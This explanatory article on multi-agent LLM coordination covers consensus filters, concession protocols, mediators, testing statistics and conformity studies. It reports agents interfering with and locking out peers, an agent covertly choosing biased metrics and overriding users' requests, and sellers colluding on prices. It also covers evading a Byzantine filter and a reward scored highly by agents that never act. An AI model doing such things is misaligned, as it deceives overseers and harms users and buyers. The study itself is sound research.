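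The attackers were easy to defeat, because their prompts told them to push towards the ends of the range and didn't mention the filter. This also explains why the filter kept working with more than seven hostile agents. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range. In a second network, where each agent saw only some of the others, the filter added little because agreement was already common without it.

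If all agents see the same proposals, code could finish in one step by taking the middle number, without a language model. This fails when hostile agents can tell different agents different things, and exact agreement then requires at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages. The filter also needs options that can be sorted, which rules out most plans and written answers.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which applies the same family of filters to language models, describes a weakness in each of two alternatives. Choosing the answers that agents say they are most confident in assumes that hostile agents report their confidence honestly. Having a leader run the vote can be slow, because several hostile leaders in a row force repeated elections.

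### Conceding step by step

Agents that do care which option wins need rules for giving way. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a textbook protocol in which two agents make proposals simultaneously in each round. After the first round, each agent can either repeat its last proposal or concede by proposing something better for the other agent than its last proposal.

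The agents reach agreement when one of them proposes something that the other likes at least as much as its own current proposal. If both proposals meet this condition, a coin toss determines which is adopted. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation fails and both get zero. With finitely many options, the protocol always ends, because each concession gives the other agent more than before and so can't repeat an earlier one. But it may end in failure, and the rules don't specify which agent should concede.

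The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an answer in 1930. Each agent calculates its willingness to risk failure:

(payoff from its own offer − payoff from the other's offer) / payoff from its own offer.

The numerator is what the agent loses by accepting the other's offer, and the denominator is what it loses if the negotiation fails. The agent with the lower score concedes, and if the scores are equal, both concede. In the two-slot game, agent 1 proposes the morning, which is worth three to it, and agent 2 proposes the afternoon, which is worth two to agent 1. Agent 1's score is (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3, and agent 2's is the same.

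John Harsanyi later gave a reason for using this fraction. If agent 1 holds out for three points and agent 2 refuses with probability *p*, agent 1 averages 3(1 − *p*) points. Accepting the afternoon gives it two points for certain, so holding out is better only if *p* is below 1/3, which is agent 1's score.

Because the scores are equal, both agents concede, so agent 1 now proposes the afternoon and agent 2 the morning. The agents that copied each other's bookings made the same swap and repeated it forever. Here, each agent prefers the other's new proposal to its own, so the protocol declares an agreement and tosses a coin.

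If agent 2 instead valued the afternoon at five, its score would be (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6, so agent 1 would concede and they would meet in the afternoon. In general, the agent whose proposal has the lower product of the two agents' payoffs concedes. Here the morning has a product of 3 × 2 = 6 and the afternoon 2 × 5 = 10. If both agents follow Zeuthen's rule to the end, they reach an agreement with the highest possible product, and no other agreement is better for one agent without being worse for the other.

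The agents don't need to measure payoffs on a common scale, because each agent's scale cancels out of its fraction. If an agent's payoff from failing to agree isn't zero, the agent must subtract that payoff from the denominator.

### Where the concession rule breaks down

The rule gives agents a reason to cheat when their scores are equal. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will concede, it can hold out and get three points for certain, while the coin would give it an average of 2.5. If both hold out, both get nothing. Endriss notes that agents can randomise instead. In the two-slot game, each would concede with probability 0.8, because conceding and holding out then both average 2.4 points. Neither agent can gain by changing its own probability, but the negotiation fails 4% of the time.

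A simpler protocol removes this temptation. Each agent makes one proposal, the proposal with the higher product wins, and a coin flip settles ties. Each agent's best proposal is the option it likes most among those with the highest product. In the two-slot game, both products are six, so the coin flip decides at once and each agent averages 2.5.

Both protocols require agents to know one another's payoffs, and an agent can gain by misreporting its own. Agent 2 would get the afternoon by falsely claiming to value it at five. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, gives an example in which an agent does this by hiding part of its work. Two couriers each have letters for the same two addresses. The round trips are four and two kilometres, so each courier would travel six kilometres alone. If they divide the addresses, the one who takes the long trip saves two kilometres and the other saves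 four. They toss a coin for the short trip, so each saves three kilometres on average.

Now suppose one courier hides its letter for the nearer address. It then appears to have only the four-kilometre trip to make, so it would seem to gain nothing by taking that trip. The only division that seems to help both couriers therefore gives it the short trip, which saves it four kilometres for certain and lets it deliver the hidden letter on the way.

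With three or more agents, it isn't obvious what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions. If a new proposal only has to be better for one other agent, negotiation may never end, because an agent can alternate between a proposal that suits agent 2 and one that suits agent 3. The other six definitions guarantee that negotiation ends, including the strictest, which requires the new proposal to be better for every other agent. In practice, the protocol also needs a deadline for each move, with silence counting as a refusal to concede.

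Larger groups can't always replace one negotiation with a series of deals between pairs. Suppose three agents in a circle each hold their second-favourite of three machines, and each one's favourite belongs to its left-hand neighbour. Any swap between two of them leaves one with its least favourite, so no pair will agree to trade. If all three pass their machines to the right at the same time, each gets its favourite.

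### A signal that everyone follows

The agents could also skip the negotiation and reach a correlated equilibrium by following a shared random signal, such as the coin toss in the two-slot game. Aumann introduced this idea in 1974.

A *mediator* that makes private recommendations can sometimes do better than a public coin. The following game uses payoffs from one of Aumann's examples, as Forges and Ray (2024) present it in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*. Two agents share a server, and each chooses a small or a large job.

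| | Agent 2: small job | Agent 2: large job |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: small job** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1: large job** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The total is highest when both agents run small jobs, but each would then gain by switching to a large one. If a public coin flip determines which agent runs the large job, each gets 4.5 on average. A mediator can instead pick with equal probability among the three outcomes with at most one large job, and tell each agent only its own job.

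An agent told to run a large job knows that the other was told to run a small one, so it obeys and gets seven points. An agent told to run a small job knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to run a small or a large one. It averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying, so it obeys too. Each agent averages five points overall. The recommendations must stay private, because an agent told to run a small job would switch to a large one if it could see that the other had also been told to run a small job.

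If the mediator picks two small jobs half the time and each unequal pair a quarter of the time, the expected total rises to 10.5, compared with 9.33 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports the same two totals for a game of this kind and describes the mediator as a random seed that both agents receive before acting. A shared seed is enough for a public coin, but if the recommendations are private, the agents must not compute the draw themselves, because each would then learn the other's recommendation.

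Finding a good signal is easier than finding a mixed Nash equilibrium. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) explains that the conditions under which agents obey a signal are linear in the probabilities, so a coordinator can choose the best signal by linear programming. The calculation still grows quickly with the number of agents, because every joint action needs its own probability.

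People follow such signals often but not always. Forges and Ray describe an experiment in which players followed about 75% of recommendations when following them was an equilibrium and 53% when it wasn't. In other experiments, people were less likely to comply when the recommended outcome was more unequal, and plain recommendations worked better than coded ones.

### Letting a mediator act

A mediator can also choose actions for agents that delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma where each agent can take one point or give the other three, the mediator could announce that it will give on behalf of both agents if both delegate, but take on an agent's behalf if only that agent delegates. Each gets three points if both delegate, and an agent that refuses while the other delegates gets at most one.

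*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play hurts the group. Each agent proposed a mediator and voted for all the proposals it approved of. The winning proposal took effect, with ties broken at random. In another version, the agents proposed and voted on contracts that required payments for certain actions.

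The table gives average payoffs on a scale where zero means everyone acts selfishly and one means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

| Rules | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no added rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
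| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Showing agents a new partner's past behaviour in each round worked less well, with scores of 0.23 to 0.32. Theory alone doesn't predict these differences, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these added rules, while general selfishness also remains one. The weaker models gained less from a mediator. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged only 0.24 with one.

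These rules take effect only if someone enforces them. Agents must not be able to take back their delegation, and the mediator must follow its announced plan. The voting step matters too, because agents that negotiate freely over which mediator to use could fail to agree on that instead.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents had a conflict and no protocol for resolving it. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

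The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, protected their own and sometimes hid what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- *Force*: one agent shut the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one agent gave up.
- *Truce*: all three agreed to a resolution.
- *Unsettled*: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

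Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Episodes with Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But more capable models weren't always more peaceful before settling. In some Mythos episodes, one agent won by force, then undid this and agreed to a truce.

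When a conflict ends by force, the outcome is stable because the excluded agents can no longer act, but nobody has agreed to it. Truces usually began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. Many then apologised in written notes, removed the obstacles they had created, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep it. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their users' requests.

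This contest worked as a protocol, because it ended and all three agents accepted the same result. But two users didn't get what they had asked for, and the agents decided this without consulting them. Fairer measures wouldn't have solved this problem, because the users hadn't authorised their agents to let a contest decide their requests.

Agents can safely settle a conflict themselves when their instructions leave room for it. The person behind agent 1 prefers the morning but will accept the afternoon, so agent 1 can concede. In the programming task, each agent had only one acceptable outcome, and any agreement required at least two agents to abandon their instructions. A designer can detect this kind of conflict before negotiation starts by having each user list the outcomes their agent may accept. If no outcome appears on every list, the agents should refer the conflict to a person.

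The agents should also refer the decision to a person if the time limit passes without agreement, or if one agent could get its way only by interfering with another's work or access. That person must have authority over all the requests, since one of three users can't cancel the other two users' requests. Until the person answers, the agents should leave the shared work as it is. Referral protects safety, but the process may not end promptly, so urgent tasks also need a default that the users have approved in advance.

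## Testing the group and judging what it settles on

A protocol that works in theory can fail in practice, because language models may not follow it and messages may arrive in an order the designer never considered. The designer therefore needs to run the group many times before relying on it. These runs should show whether the group settles on a joint action and whether that action is good, since some groups settle quickly and firmly on a bad one.

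### A test procedure

1. Fix the response budget, which is the number of rounds, messages or minutes that a run may use, and decide what will count as settled.
2. Log every statement and every joint action in order.
3. Repeat the run with different schedules, group sizes and opening positions.
4. When the group has settled, disturb it and see whether it returns.
5. Judge the final joint action by how well it does the task.

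If the round budget is too small, a test can record a group as failing to agree when it only needed more rounds. For example, the averaging agents with a self-weight of 0.9 needed 17 rounds to come within a minute of each other, so a ten-round budget would have cut them off.

"Settled" should also be defined before the first run, because it is easy to read agreement into a log afterwards. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same word. They counted a group of *N* agents as settled when 98% of its last 3*N* meetings had produced a match. Each agent took part in about six of those meetings and could remember only five, so by then most agents' memories contained little except agreement. If a group still hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds of *N* meetings each, the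 run stopped.

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) uses a log that lists events in order, with the run, time, event type, agent role and content of each. A group that exchanges messages also needs a record of what each agent had read when it acted. Without this, an agent that acted on an old message can look stubborn. The log should also keep any output that the software couldn't interpret, because an agent whose commands never take effect may otherwise seem to be waiting.

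The schedules should include one in which messages arrive late and one in which all the agents update at once, because agents that copy each other then keep swapping positions forever. Three schedules, three group sizes and four sets of opening positions already make 36 combinations. The tester can run each combination a few times to look for weak spots, then use most of the remaining runs to test the arrangement that will be deployed.

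A tester can disturb the group by changing an action, delaying a message, restarting an agent without its memory or removing an option. Suppose the two copying agents have both booked the morning, and the tester changes agent 2's booking to the afternoon. Depending on who acts next, they may return to the morning, move to the afternoon or keep swapping slots. The morning was a stable joint action, so a tester who only watched the undisturbed group would not have seen how easily one change could end it.

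### Telling the failures apart in a log

| What the log contains | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A joint action returns after different ones | Oscillation | Whether it keeps returning in a longer run |
| The joint action stays the same and the task makes no progress | Deadlock | Whether each agent is waiting or blocked |
| The joint action stays the same and the task is done | The group has settled | Whether it returns after a disturbance |
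| Actions are still changing, without a repeat, when the budget runs out | Nothing yet | Whether a longer run settles |

The tester should report timed-out runs separately from deadlocks. DPBench, for example, counts a run that times out without enough progress as a deadlock, so its deadlock count includes both stuck groups and slow ones.

Agents can keep acting without making progress, as when two robots each keep backing away to let the other pass. This is usually called *livelock*. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis, also describes a kind of oscillation in which clearing one deadlock causes another, and clearing that one brings back the first. A log of successfully cleared deadlocks could therefore come from a group that makes no progress.

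A repeated joint action doesn't prove that agents with memory are in a cycle. Suppose the two schedulers copy each other, but after three mismatches both book the morning. Their bookings are morning and afternoon, afternoon and morning, morning and afternoon, and then both morning. The first and third pairs are identical, but the agents' memories changed in between. To confirm a cycle in agents that don't use randomness, the tester has to compare the whole state, including memories, unread messages and the position in the schedule. If all of that repeats, the cycle will continue as long as the schedule does.

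If the agents act randomly, a repeat of the whole state doesn't prove that the group will never settle. Two mismatched agents that each switch with probability 0.9 will usually swap slots, so their log looks like oscillation, but the swapping could end in any round. The tester can save the repeated state, restart the group from it many times and count how many runs settle. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation* similarly treats repeated actions as a reason to look closer, not as an automatic signal to stop.

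Sorting thousands of logs by hand is slow, so a tester may want a language model to label them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that statistics computed directly from such labels can produce false findings even when the model agrees well with human raters. The tester can correct the statistics by having people label a random sample and using it to estimate the model's errors. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

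### How many runs are enough

Suppose a group runs 20 times and never deadlocks. The usual 95% range for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for an observed rate *p* in *n* runs. With no deadlocks, *p* and the standard error are both zero, so the range has no width, which would mean that the group certainly never deadlocks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports zero-width ranges in real results from a 20-question benchmark. Its simulations show that the method also overstates certainty in less extreme cases. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

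The Wilson interval contains every true rate *r* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from *r* itself. If there were no deadlocks, this means *r* ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), which gives:

upper limit = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84).

| Runs without a deadlock | Highest plausible deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 35 | 10% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
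| 380 | 1% |

A group that deadlocks in 16% of runs would still complete 20 runs in a row without a deadlock about 3% of the time. If one deadlock occurs in 380 runs, the upper limit on the deadlock rate rises to 1.5%, and bringing it back to 1% takes a total of about 560 runs with no further deadlocks.

These figures are valid only if the runs are independent. If a tester runs each of 19 sets of opening positions 20 times, the opening positions may largely determine the outcome. In the extreme case, the 380 runs give only 19 independent results, and the upper limit is 17%. Bowyer and colleagues warn about the same problem with test questions that share a passage of text. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so 380 clean runs with agents taking turns don't show what happens when agents update simultaneously.

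Comparing two protocols also takes many runs. If one deadlocks 20% of the time and the other 10%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A high score with no meals

A group can avoid deadlock and still achieve nothing. The researchers behind DPBench found an extreme case in June 2026. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, gave each group of philosophers five rounds, with one turn each per round in a shuffled order, and combined four measures into one reward:

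reward = 1 if there was no deadlock + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × variance in meals − 0.1 × share of actions spent waiting.

Throughput is the number of meals divided by the number of turns. The table gives averages over 30 episodes with five philosophers.

| Model | Reward | Deadlocks | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
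| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on this reward | 0.092 | 90% | 0.2 |

Mistral's philosophers never ate, but they scored 0.827 because they avoided deadlock in 83% of episodes and the scoring deducted almost nothing for waiting. Mistral scored higher than four of the other six models, even though the philosophers running those four models did eat.

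The formula can penalise eating. A meal takes three turns, two to pick up the forks and one to eat, so no philosopher could eat more than once in five rounds. A single meal adds 0.02 to the reward for throughput but subtracts about 0.05 because the other four philosophers did not eat. If deadlock and waiting are the same, episodes with two or three meals also score lower than episodes with none, and the reward is higher only when at least four philosophers eat.

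In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored a perfect 1.0 because the software couldn't read any of its commands. Its philosophers did nothing, so they neither deadlocked nor chose to wait.

Training Qwen on this reward didn't help, although there was only one training run and the trained and original versions differed by a single deadlock in 30 episodes. In the smaller experiment, the trained version of another model, Qwen3-8B, scored higher than the original with five rounds (0.54 to 0.09) but lower with fifteen (0.17 to 0.24). Each figure comes from only ten episodes. A tester should therefore report separate numbers for deadlocks, meals and how evenly the agents share the meals, and do so for more than one number of rounds.

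The measure of success must also include the joint action's effects on people outside the group. In an experiment by Anthropic, three to eight selling agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This joint action is stable and profitable for the sellers, but at the buyers' expense.

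### Following the majority

When no agent has a reason to prefer one option, agents can settle by copying the most common choice. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this in *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale* (Science Advances, 2026). According to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), each agent in a group started with one of two arbitrary letters. Agents then took turns seeing a list of the others' current letters and choosing again. They had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

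In groups of 50, with about ten updates per agent, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. With most models, agents followed the majority less strongly in larger groups. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the estimated limits on the size of a group that can coordinate as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that a group beyond its limit tends to split into two factions that each keep their own choice. All these models are at least two years old, and the stronger ones generally had higher limits.

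A follow-up study added preferences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that one equation fitted nearly all the choices:

probability of choosing the first option = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own preference for the first option.

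Suppose the model has no preference, so *h* is zero, and 60% of the group holds the first option. With β = 2, the next agent chooses it with probability 69%, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, which is below the dividing line of β = 1, the probability is only 55%, and the majority shrinks towards an even split.

Now suppose β = 2 and *h* = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first option 60% of the time, and a large group that starts evenly split will settle on that option. But if slightly more than 60% of the group starts on the second option, conformity outweighs the preference, and the group settles with about 96% of agents on the second option, even though each of them would be more likely to choose the first if it saw an even split.

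De Marzo and colleagues found this pattern in groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. They ran each of seven opening splits 25 times. For the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always settled on the first. When 70% of agents started on the second, some groups settled on each, and when 90% did, virtually all groups settled on the second. A test that used only even splits would not have shown this effect of the opening split. For "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every group settled on renewable energy, whatever the opening split. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles against its usual preference, whether or not that preference is right.

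They also disturbed settled groups by adding agents that never changed their opinion and later removing them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite side, and it stayed there after they were removed. On the energy question, a similar group returned to its original position after the added agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them. The agents had no memory, so the disturbance could have a lasting effect only through the group's current split of opinions.

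### How group size changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues' agents saw much less of the group. Each met one partner at a time and chose one of two words, earning 100 points if the choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, so it could have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues measured each model's probability of choosing each word after each possible memory, which let them simulate very large groups without running the model again. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, which they chose because language models are often biased about them.

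Individual preferences predicted a group's choice poorly. Some groups strengthened the preference their agents started with, while others developed one the agents didn't have. GPT-4o agents with empty memories were neutral between "White" and "African", but among groups that reached agreement, 60% of those with 3 agents chose "African", as did 72% of those with 10, 98% of those with 100, and all of those with 1,000.

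A group could also reverse its agents' preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". This is possible because an agent makes its first choice with an empty memory, and after a few matches and mismatches it may lean the other way. In a standard mathematical model where each agent's bias stays fixed, groups can only strengthen the bias.

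Most groups eventually settled, but large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" did not, because neither word was a stable joint action for them. When nearly all the agents used one word, their own responses moved the group back to a mix of both.

The size at which a group's choice became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A tester who tries only small groups may therefore see mixed outcomes where the full-sized group would always make the same choice. In the Science Advances study, by contrast, larger groups had more trouble agreeing. Unlike in the other experiment, each agent in that study had to respond to a list of everyone's choices, which got longer as the group grew. Neither experiment mixed different models in one group.

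### Unanimous and wrong

No option was correct in these experiments. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether unanimity is evidence that a group has found the correct answer when there is one. It used 2,400 questions, of which 1,700 had a reference answer. Three copies of a small open model answered separately, then spent three rounds reading one another's answers and answering again. As a control, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers.

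| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first majority vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with the control | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| 2–1 splits that became unanimous on the majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The third row counts only splits that ended in unanimity. Debate improved accuracy very little, and the gain for Llama could be chance. Counting unreadable first answers as wrong would have put the gain at about three points, which is another reason to log them. The increase in unanimous errors was clearer. When the first majority was wrong, debates among Qwen or Llama agents ended with all three on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% in the control.

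To measure how much evidence the agreement provides, Batra and colleagues calculated the number of effective independent voters:

3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right. If they are right or wrong independently, ρ is zero and the group counts as three voters. If they always succeed or fail together, ρ is one and the group counts as one. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. Further rounds rarely brought second thoughts. In 70–90% of the twelve-round debates, no agent changed its answer after turn 1.

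A group can also settle on the wrong answer because the decisive facts never reach everyone. In Anthropic's *hidden-profile* tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all the agents knew favoured the worse option, while facts only one agent knew showed that the other was better. The agents held a discussion and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes.

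Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the task was easy. The groups failed because agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press it once the others seemed to agree.

### When following the majority helps

Conformity also lets a large group agree without a leader. In De Marzo and colleagues' equation, a large group with no preference can reach a lasting majority only if β is above one, which is also the condition for a lasting majority to form around an option its agents like less. Making agents more conformist therefore makes agreement more likely, but it also makes mistakes harder to undo because the majority can override a stronger preference. With β = 2, a group can stay with the option its agents like less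 even if an agent facing an even split would choose the preferred option up to 74% of the time. With β = 3, this rises to 93%.

If the options are equally good, such as two names for the same file, the group loses nothing by settling on whichever one first gets a majority. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that agents that stay coordinated could form groups larger than any human team, but also said that the experiment showed only "a basic ingredient" of working together on complex tasks.

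Majorities can also be informative when the options differ in quality. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019), a review of research on people, notes that mathematical models and simulations support following the majority. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they have copied one another, it is right only 70% of the time. Agents should therefore record their answers before they see anyone else's, and only then follow the majority.

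*The marginal majority effect* (2026), which isn't about AI agents, examines what happens when an option's chance of being chosen jumps as it overtakes another in popularity. A worse option always locked in when the jump was large enough to offset the effect of quality, but rarely did otherwise. A tester can look for the same jump by giving an agent made-up figures for an option's support, some just below one half and some just above, and comparing its choices.

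Voting first would not fix the hidden-profile groups, because each agent's own facts mostly point to the wrong option. These groups need to pool their facts before anyone states a preference. Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter could lead them to trust a false report. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The reports overlapped, so a false one eventually contradicted an honest one. Designers can create the same kind of overlap by giving important facts to at least two agents, so that the group can more easily confirm true reports and catch false ones.
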